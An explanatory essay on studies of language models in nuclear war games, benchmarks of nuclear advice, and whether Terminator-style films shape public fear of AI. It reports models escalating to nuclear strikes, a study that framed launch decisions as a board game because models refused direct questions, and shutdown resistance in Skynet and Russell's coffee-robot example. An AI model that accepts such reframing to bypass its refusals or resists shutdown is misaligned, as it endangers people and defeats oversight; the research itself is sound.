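Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

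A turn works as follows.

1. Each model assesses the situation and predicts what its opponent will do.
2. It announces a move and then chooses one, which may be different.
3. Both moves take effect at the same time, and territory shifts towards the side that acted more aggressively.
4. If a move is nuclear, there is a 5% to 15% chance that the program replaces it with one that is one to three steps more extreme. Only the model that made the move learns that this was an accident.

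The models choose from 30 moves, which Payne adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder from the 1960s. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returns all forces to their starting positions, and eleven are hostile but not nuclear. The other ten range from a nuclear warning, through strikes on military targets, to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

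The table shows how far each model went, as a share of the 14 times it played a leader. Each model played 13 games, including one against a copy of itself, which counts twice because the model played both leaders.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a nuclear warning | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| At least the level of a battlefield strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a threat against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
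| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% (one game) | 14% (two games, both by accident) |

At least one side reached the level of a battlefield strike in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The number of games with a nuclear explosion may be slightly lower, because Payne includes every move above a limited strike, and two of those moves are only threats to attack whole cities.

All-out war was much rarer. It happened three times, and only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen several battlefield strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, and the accident rule escalated both choices to all-out war.

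In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions. The mildest move they made was to return to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Nuclear moves worked badly as a way to make the opponent back down, since it reduced its aggression after only a quarter of them.

### What the game rewarded

The rules gave the models little reason to concede. A model that pulled back while its opponent attacked lost territory at once, and a large enough lead ended the game. Victory depended on territory, not on the number of dead. A threat against cities carried little weight until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the first strike made later threats more valuable. Payne hid the numerical values of the moves, but the models could see the territorial balance change.

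In *WarGames*, WOPR gives up because it cannot find a nuclear war that anyone wins. Every one of Payne's games produced a winner, so his models could not have learned the same lesson.

Some of the briefings also pushed towards nuclear use. In one scenario, both sides read that whoever strikes first will probably survive, and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". According to another, the taboo on nuclear weapons exists for good reason, but all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. The models are told that one country's leader is unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so a model that boasts of its unpredictable reputation may be following its instructions.

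Payne replies that all three models had the same briefings and still behaved very differently, whichever country they played. This is good evidence that the models differ, but a calmer briefing might still have made all of them less violent.

The effect of deadlines is hard to isolate for a similar reason. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a battlefield strike in one of its five games without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. But the scenarios with deadlines include the two with the most alarming briefings, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story around it.

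*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that under the accident rule the program caused twice as many all-out wars as the models did, and that Payne's charts count the program's moves as the models' own. The criticism is fair for all-out war. It matters less for the findings about smaller strikes, because GPT-5.2 was already close to the top of the ladder when the accidents happened.

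In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a researcher writing for RUSI, a London defence institute, objects more broadly that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. The researcher describes work on a more concrete scenario, a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030.

### Other experiments, other rates

Models had also escalated in a study before Payne's. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues ran war games among invented countries with five earlier models. According to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some games ended in nuclear use. The worst of the five was the only one its developer had not trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers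 and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the kind they prefer.

Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* compares the two studies and concludes that little has changed. It quotes what a version of GPT-4 said about nuclear weapons in the earlier study: "We have it! Let's use it." But nuclear use was rare in the 2024 study and nearly universal in Payne's games. This difference doesn't establish that newer models are more warlike, because Payne's games were nuclear crises from the start and had different rules. Payne's results do suggest that training with human feedback is not enough to prevent nuclear use in such a game.

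A much larger test produced a very different rate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 situations written by specialists. It varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis questions, every model recommended using a nuclear weapon less than 2% of the time. Depending on the model, 8% to 22% of answers recommended threatening to use one.

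Part of the gap comes from how the two studies count. Payne counts games, and an average game contained about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

The chance per choice would have to be about 9% to reach 95%. So a model that seems restrained in a single answer can still be dangerous over a long crisis. But repetition alone does not explain Payne's result. His models also faced an opponent that kept escalating, and they were playing to win territory.

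The study by Jensen and colleagues has its own limits. The models chose from a short list of options and could not negotiate, and no human experts answered the same questions for comparison. The models' answers were also inconsistent. All five attempts agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others.

At the other extreme, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presented the decision as a move in a board game. The model advised a country whose leaders expected to win. The enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and the instructions never mentioned civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, even when its side was already certain to win. In Jensen and colleagues' test, the same model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

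Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. The refusals support the objection that models behave recklessly in these experiments because nothing is at stake. They are only partly reassuring, since a user could describe a real decision as a game.

### How the 95% travelled

Payne published his paper on 17 February 2026. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a commentary on the paper's media coverage, found almost none until *New Scientist* wrote about the paper on 25 February. The US defence secretary and Anthropic were in a public confrontation that week, which may have made editors more interested in the paper.

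Payne himself had taken the title of his essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026) from *WarGames*, and had written on his Substack page that the simulation was "a WOPR". *In Wargame Simulations, AI Models Keep Threatening to Nuke Each Other* (2026) opened with the same line, but argued that the models behaved much like human leaders, who have often made nuclear threats. *AI goes nuclear war game study raises hard questions about machine judgment* (2026) began with the machine in Cold War science fiction that orders a strike without fear or conscience. Attack of the Fanboy's *AIs show bizarre nuclear trigger-happiness in war game simulations* instead called the study "Fallout IRL" (in real life), referring to a video game about life after a nuclear war.

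Reporters had more trouble with the numbers, which the university presented confusingly. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% to warnings in its headline and to battlefield use in a quotation from Payne. Both are correct, because both sides gave nuclear warnings in 20 games and at least one side reached the level of a battlefield strike in 20 games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gave about 75% for battlefield use, which is close to Payne's figure for threats against cities.

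Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* distinguished battlefield strikes from all-out attacks, but its headline said the chatbots had launched three all-out attacks, two of which were accidents. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrote that AI systems tend to go nuclear "when left to their own devices", but in 18 of the 21 games the program made at least one move more extreme than the model had chosen. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) said all three models seemed willing to use the weapons without reservations in several scenarios, although GPT-5.2 tried to restrict its strikes to military targets.

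The least accurate headline is the OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026). It is the title of an entry, with a summary written by an AI system, in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that the organisation runs for its member governments.

### Are the models copying the stories?

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which presumably includes plots and discussions of *WarGames*, *Colossus* and *The Terminator*. A model put in charge of missiles might therefore act like the machines in those stories.

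Payne's games are weak evidence for this, because his models played human leaders, not machines. President Alpha was a young, Harvard-educated leader worried about looking weak, and Premier Beta was a cunning party boss of humble origins. Payne based their countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. If the models were copying anyone, it was more likely Cold War leaders and strategists than Colossus. Payne suggests that the models may have learned from strategic writing that treats battlefield nuclear weapons as usable.

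*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) puts language models in the fictional machine's position. The researchers had a language model recall the key decisions of robots and AI systems in 824 works, mostly science fiction but including 95 scientific books. The model turned these decisions into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. People then judged a smaller set of 51 questions and 264 answers, and the researchers used the judgments everyone agreed on.

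By that standard, the machines in the original works behaved acceptably 21.2% of the time. A current model scored 79.4%, and 95.8% when the researchers gave it a list of rules drawn from the same kind of stories. On the question based on Skynet, the model with such rules rejected the nuclear strike and accepted the six peaceful alternatives.

The model did not copy the machines' decisions when it was given acceptable alternatives. But recognising a good answer in a list is easier than behaving well through a long crisis. When the researchers added instructions designed to make the model misbehave, its score without the rules fell to 23.3%, close to that of the fictional machines. The questions are also an unreliable record of the stories. The model that wrote them described Skynet's attack as a logical decision to save the planet, but in the film Skynet attacks because it sees humans as a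 threat to itself.

Touchent found a possible cultural influence in the opposite direction. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning the board game, it launched in 40% of English runs and in no Japanese runs. In a separate test with English instructions, telling it to reason in Japanese cut launches from 93% to 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese text preserves the memory of the atomic bombings, including through works such as *Godzilla* and *Barefoot Gen*. But French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches to zero in the first test, and France has no comparable history. None of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

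Researchers have to change the text and retrain the model to find out whether a kind of text causes a behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. They varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training of the kind developers use to make models helpful and safe weakened these effects but did not remove them.

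This is the best evidence that models can learn a role from what people write about AI. But the extra documents were written for the experiment, so the result does not show how much harm a novel or a film plot does when mixed with the rest of a model's training data. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the experiment was not about nuclear weapons.

To test the claim about doomsday stories, researchers would need to vary both the models' training data and the role they play. They could train two sets of models that are identical except that one set's training data includes stories about hostile machines and the other's includes the same amount of unrelated fiction. Each model would then play Payne's game twice, once as a president and once as a computer in charge of the arsenal. If the stories matter, only the first set should play more aggressively as the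 computer than as the president.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models that had read the stories used nuclear weapons in 60% of games as a computer and 40% as a president, while the others did so in 42% and 40%. The effect of the stories on the computer's role would be

(60 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 18 percentage points

The 40% that both sets share as president would need another explanation, such as the scoring rules or the strategic books. The experiment would be hard to run. Models small enough to train repeatedly may be too weak to play a long crisis, and models that can play one are very expensive to train even once.

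## The Terminator, and whether films cause the fear

*The Terminator* is so widely known that it is an obvious case for testing whether fiction causes public fear, but its fame also makes the test difficult, because few people who have never come across it are available for comparison. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by keeping stories about hostile machines out of its training data.

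### Why Skynet attacks

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the year 2029 explains the coming war to the woman he has been sent to protect. A company called Cyberdyne built Skynet, a network of defence computers, for the American military, which trusted it to run everything. Skynet became intelligent, saw all people, not just the enemy, as a threat, and decided within a microsecond to exterminate them. The soldier says the survivors did not know who had started the war.

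The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), describes the steps. Cyberdyne's computers fly American stealth bombers without crews and with a perfect record, so Congress funds Skynet, which takes over strategic defence from human decision-makers on 4 August 1997. It learns quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet fires American missiles at Russia.

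Congress's reasoning has a gap. A bomber's flights, however many, can show whether its computer can fly it, but not how the computer will behave when its owners try to switch it off.

Skynet attacks Russia because it expects the Russians to fire back and kill its enemies in America. Strategists call this a catalytic war, one that a third party provokes between two others. The plan works only if Russia retaliates, so everything the Russians have done to make their threat credible helps Skynet. A dead hand like Perimeter would make retaliation even more certain.

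The attempted shutdown also removes Skynet's reason to wait. In the earlier model of an attack with poison, a machine that expected its owners to switch it off would attack even if it would probably fail. Skynet's operators are already trying to switch it off, so it has nothing to lose by attacking, however small its chance of success. The operators would have been safer if they had disconnected the missiles first.

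Colossus, in the same position, would probably have threatened to destroy a city unless the operators stopped trying to switch it off. The film does not explain why Skynet makes no such threat, but if it had, the people who wanted to switch it off would still have been alive.

In the second film, Skynet kills three billion people, about half of the world's population in 1997. Its ordinary nuclear arsenal does roughly what the cobalt bomb was supposed to do, but leaves enough survivors for a long war. The film's hero is also a machine. The resistance has reprogrammed a Terminator, one of Skynet's killer robots, to protect a boy and obey him. The film earned about $520 million, so a large audience saw a robot portrayed as more reliable than most of the adult characters.

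### How Skynet became shorthand

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) treats the *Terminator* series as the model for most shows about AI going wrong, in which a huge AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. It lists *Colossus* as a variation, although *Colossus* came out fourteen years before the first *Terminator* film. *The Terminator* became the standard because it was much more famous.

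People now use the name without explaining it, as Luke O'Brien did in his reply to the proposal for an American dead hand and Ross Douthat did in his 2025 interview about *AI 2027*. British tabloids often put a photograph of a Terminator beside even harmless news about AI, according to *Scary Robots*, a 2019 survey of the British public by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal.

Cameron has encouraged the comparison. In 2023 he told a Canadian broadcaster that he had warned people in 1984 and they had not listened. In August 2025 he told *Rolling Stone* that there was still a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if people combined AI with weapons, including nuclear weapons. But his reasoning had changed. He said that decisions in war had become so fast that only a superintelligence might be able to keep up. He hoped that people would keep a human in the loop, but admitted that humans had made dangerous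 mistakes too. This argument is closer to McKittrick's reason for removing the launch crews in *WarGames* than to anything in *The Terminator*, because it does not require a machine that becomes self-aware. Cameron does not oppose AI in general, and in 2024 he joined the board of Stability AI, which makes image generators.

### Does the picture mislead people?

Many people who study AI dislike the comparison. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, written with a Cambridge research centre, examined the limitations of the usual stories. Cave and Dihal, who belong to that centre, and Coughlan found that a quarter of the people who described AI in their survey mentioned robots. They worry that people who imagine AI with a body will think about robots carrying guns and overlook programs that treat some groups unfairly. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in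 *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, add that stories about superintelligent machines leave out the officials and companies that decide to build real machines.

The usual reply is that the main worry is right even though the films get the details wrong. A machine could resist being switched off without hating people or being conscious. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop anyone from disabling it, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. Scott and Yampolskiy answer the charge of scaremongering by citing the argument, from a book on the Bhopal chemical disaster, that the public has a right to know the worst a hazardous technology could do.

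They also give an example of a film making people less careful. When a robot with a smiling face stopped obeying astronauts on the International Space Station, observers could not resist comparing it to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the comparison obscured the real risk of a computer failing there. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, similarly suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot.

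The British survey partly tests whether Skynet distracts people from more ordinary problems. It found that 51% were concerned that AI would replace people in jobs and relationships and make them over-reliant on machines, compared with 45% concerned that computers would become more powerful than people. More people had also heard of the first idea. So the Terminator had not stopped people from worrying about work, although it may have distracted them from subjects the survey did not cover, such as unfair programs.

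### The "killer robots" experiment

The best-known test of whether such films affect opinion concerns autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a further human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to frighten people. The American political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a survey experiment, published in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority, a website about political research.

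Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which of a list of hit films and television series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the participants answered the questions about films first, to remind them of the films before they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

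Neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers. When participants explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

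Young and Carpenter chose at random who got the reminder, so they can say it caused the change among devoted viewers. But they had no control over who had watched the films, and people who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in age, sex, education or temperament. Any of these could explain their greater opposition to the weapons.

The lack of an overall effect also needs some care. Suppose opinion was evenly divided, with 500 people in each half of the sample. The difference between the halves would have to exceed about

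1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 6.2 percentage points

to count as significant at the usual 5% level. If devoted viewers were a tenth of the sample and the reminder raised opposition among them by 20 points, opposition in the whole sample would rise by only 2 points, which a survey of this size would probably miss. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect on the general public, but it cannot exclude a small one.

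A reminder is also much weaker than a film. If most participants had already seen *The Terminator*, any effect it had on their beliefs was already present even in the half who got no reminder. The experiment measures the effect of thinking about the films again but cannot measure what people would have believed if Cameron had never made them.

### Fear without the films

Carpenter had already argued that the name "killer robots" does not create the fear. She thinks people fear the weapons because the weapons are frightening, and that campaigners use an existing concern. But she found that the name seems to affect how the media cover the campaign. A name from science fiction might therefore influence politics by attracting journalists, even if it changes few readers' minds. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter studied the campaigners themselves. She interviewed them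 and attended their events, because scholars who claim that fiction affects global policy have rarely checked by observing the people involved.

Michael Horowitz, who later helped run the British experiments on automatic threats, disagreed with some of her survey methods but not with her main finding. In Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), he said his own research showed that support rises when people read that the weapons are more necessary. Americans' views also depend heavily on whether they think the weapons make more mistakes than human operators. This suggests that much of the opposition is a practical judgment that new information can change, not just a reaction learned from films.

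Most of this evidence is American. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* introduces a newer experiment in several countries. It points out that earlier experiments often described attacks on terrorists, which may have made people more willing to approve of the weapons.

### What Britons found likely and frightening

Cave and colleagues asked what people make of the stories themselves. They surveyed 1,078 people, weighting the results to represent the British population, and gave those who had heard of AI eight short statements about its future. Respondents marked which statements they had heard before, then rated each on two ten-point scales, from concerned to excited and from unlikely to likely. For each statement, the table shows the share who had heard it, the share who gave it one of the three most concerned ratings and the share who gave it one of the three most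 likely ratings.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant and replace them | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
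| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The best-known stories did not cause the most concern, though they might be expected to if hearing a story made people afraid of it. Across the eight statements, the correlation between having heard an idea and being concerned about it is only about 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. People were as concerned about preferring AI to human company, which a fifth of them had heard of, as about being replaced, which more than half had heard of.

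The correlation between having heard an idea and thinking it likely is much stronger, at about 0.82. Repetition may make a story seem more believable. But people also talk more about things that are already starting to happen, which would produce the same pattern. Eight statements are too few to decide between these explanations.

The survey contains a little direct evidence about films. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 14 mentioned fiction, and only two of them named *The Terminator*. Fiction may still have influenced the other 608, since the question asked what AI is, not where their ideas came from. The researchers thought the number was too small to support any conclusion.

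People in lower-income groups were less likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than us (39%, compared with 47% in higher-income groups). This surprised the researchers, because tabloids often run that story. Men were more likely than women to have heard it, and the researchers suggest this may be because science fiction has mostly been aimed at boys.

The statement about powerful computers is also much milder than the plot of *The Terminator*. It does not mention war, missiles or deaths, so a person could rate it as likely while thinking only of a chess program.

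### India, Japan and Budapest

Bode and colleagues surveyed just over 500 adults in each of France, India, Japan and the United States through the polling company YouGov in December 2022 and January 2023. They asked whether portrayals of AI weapons in popular culture had influenced respondents' views on regulating such technology in real life. In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States, while 51% in Japan were unsure.

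The American figure may not contradict Young and Carpenter, who found no general effect. People are not very good at knowing what has influenced them, and Bode and colleagues did not set out to establish causes. The question also did not specify a direction, so someone might say yes because a film had made them less worried.

The results from India and Japan are hard to reconcile with the idea that films make people afraid of AI weapons. Indian respondents were among the most familiar with the stories, and only 9% said that none of the stories had influenced their thinking. Yet in a 2020 Ipsos poll, India was the only country surveyed where a majority (56%) supported autonomous weapons. In Japan, 34% said that none of the stories had influenced them, but 59% opposed the weapons in the Ipsos poll. Japan's constitution and its memory of the Second World War may explain this opposition better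 than films do. Some Japanese respondents simply wrote that there should be no war.

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what future the student expected.

Many of the students thought of *The Terminator* first when they imagined a bad future. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without being asked. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Their good futures were much vaguer and often involved robots that did the housework.

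Yet few of the students expected the bad futures to happen as shown. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, while six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it greatly exaggerated real problems, and they tended to put its worst events a century or two away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative.

The students are not representative of Hungary, let alone of other countries, and an interviewer who asks for a very bad future invites a dramatic answer. Distinguishing imagining from expecting is still useful, because a film can supply the picture that comes to mind without making the viewer think the event is likely. Many surveys mix the two. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) criticises an earlier scale of fear for a similar reason, because nobody can tell which robot or AI people have in mind when they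 answer.

### What the polls ask

Polls show that many people worry about AI destroying humanity, but the results depend on the question. Robohub discusses an older British poll in which 36% thought robots and AI threatened humanity's future, and a 2014 European survey in which 64% had a generally positive view of robots. These findings are compatible, since a person can like robots and still think they might be dangerous one day. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of American and British surveys, describes opinion as mixed, perhaps leaning towards concern.

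YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. The share who were very or somewhat concerned rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. If each poll had about a thousand respondents, a typical size, chance alone would rarely produce a six-point rise.

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, in which an AI takes over the world's nuclear arsenals, opened between the two polls. The timing fits the theory that films cause fear, but the audience was small. The film took roughly $200 million in American cinemas. At about $12 a ticket, that is about 17 million tickets, enough for 6% of American adults. For those viewers alone to account for a six-point rise in concern, nearly all of them would have had to go from unconcerned to concerned. Trailers and conversation reach more people than the film itself, but *AI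 2027* also came out that spring, and AI was constantly in the news.

In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,446 American adults about military uses of AI. Forty-eight per cent said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, 24% said it should be allowed to, and the rest were unsure. A target could be a single lorry, so these answers don't measure what people think about computers and nuclear war.

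None of these polls included a question about a machine in charge of a doomsday weapon, or even of an ordinary nuclear arsenal. YouGov asked about the end of the human race without giving a cause, so respondents could have been thinking of missiles, a disease or something they could not name. The closest measurements come from British experiments using a scenario in which Putin hands a nuclear threat to a computer, but those tested credibility and the fear of accidents, not belief in a hostile machine. These polls therefore don't show how many people fear Skynet in particular.

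### Three explanations for the same pattern

Studies have repeatedly found that people who watch more science fiction have different attitudes to new technology, including AI, robots and gene editing. Devoted viewers are more hostile to autonomous weapons, and this has at least three possible explanations. The films may make them afraid, people who are already afraid may choose the films, or world events may produce both the fear and the films.

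If the films cause the fear, people assigned to watch one should become more afraid than people assigned to watch something else. Psychologists in Germany ran such an experiment with a full-length film that had a humanlike robot in a main role. Its viewers came away with a clearer idea of what such robots are than people who saw a different film, and people with a clearer idea felt more closely connected to them. People who blame Hollywood would not expect that reaction. A film about Skynet might well have the opposite effect, so the result shows only that a robot film need not frighten its audience.

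If fearful people choose the films, fear and viewing should be correlated even if the films have no effect. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 people are anxious about technology. Half of the anxious people watch a lot of science fiction, compared with a fifth of the others. Whatever they watch, 80% of the anxious people and 45% of the others oppose autonomous weapons.

- Heavy viewers: 150 anxious people and 140 others. The opponents number 120 + 63 = 183 out of 290, or about 63%.
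- Everyone else: 150 anxious people and 560 others. The opponents number 120 + 252 = 372 out of 710, or about 52%.

The heavy viewers are 11 points more hostile to the weapons, although the films have not changed anyone's mind. A survey taken on a single date could not distinguish this gap from a real effect of the films. People's choice of films could also hide a real effect. Many science fiction fans love technology, and if they started out friendlier to robots than other people, a simple comparison would make the films look less frightening than they are.

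If films and public fear both follow events, fear should rise after a crisis or a new invention even among people who do not watch the films, and film-makers should respond at about the same time. Much of the history fits this. Szilard described his bomb on the radio years before anyone filmed one, and newspapers reported the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 before *WarGames* and *The Terminator* reached cinemas. But events cannot easily explain a difference between heavy viewers and other people who answer the same survey in the same week, because they have all lived through the same events. For events to explain the difference, heavy viewers would have to follow the news more closely or take it more seriously.

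Young and Carpenter's results count against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which any mention of killer robots frightens the general public. They also count somewhat against the second, because a reminder of the films made devoted viewers more hostile, which should not have happened if their hostility came only from temperament. This suggests that the films matter to these viewers, at least while they are thinking about them. But the reminder might have brought an old worry to mind without adding a new one.

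The Budapest interviews provide some evidence that events shape the fear. The students interviewed before ChatGPT relied mainly on films to picture AI's future, and few had used anything they considered real AI. The later group had used chatbots and image generators, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. These were different students, so other things may have changed too, but the *Terminator* films were still being shown. Some of the later students found the old stories more believable now that a computer could hold a fluent conversation, while others thought that using one showed how exaggerated the stories were.
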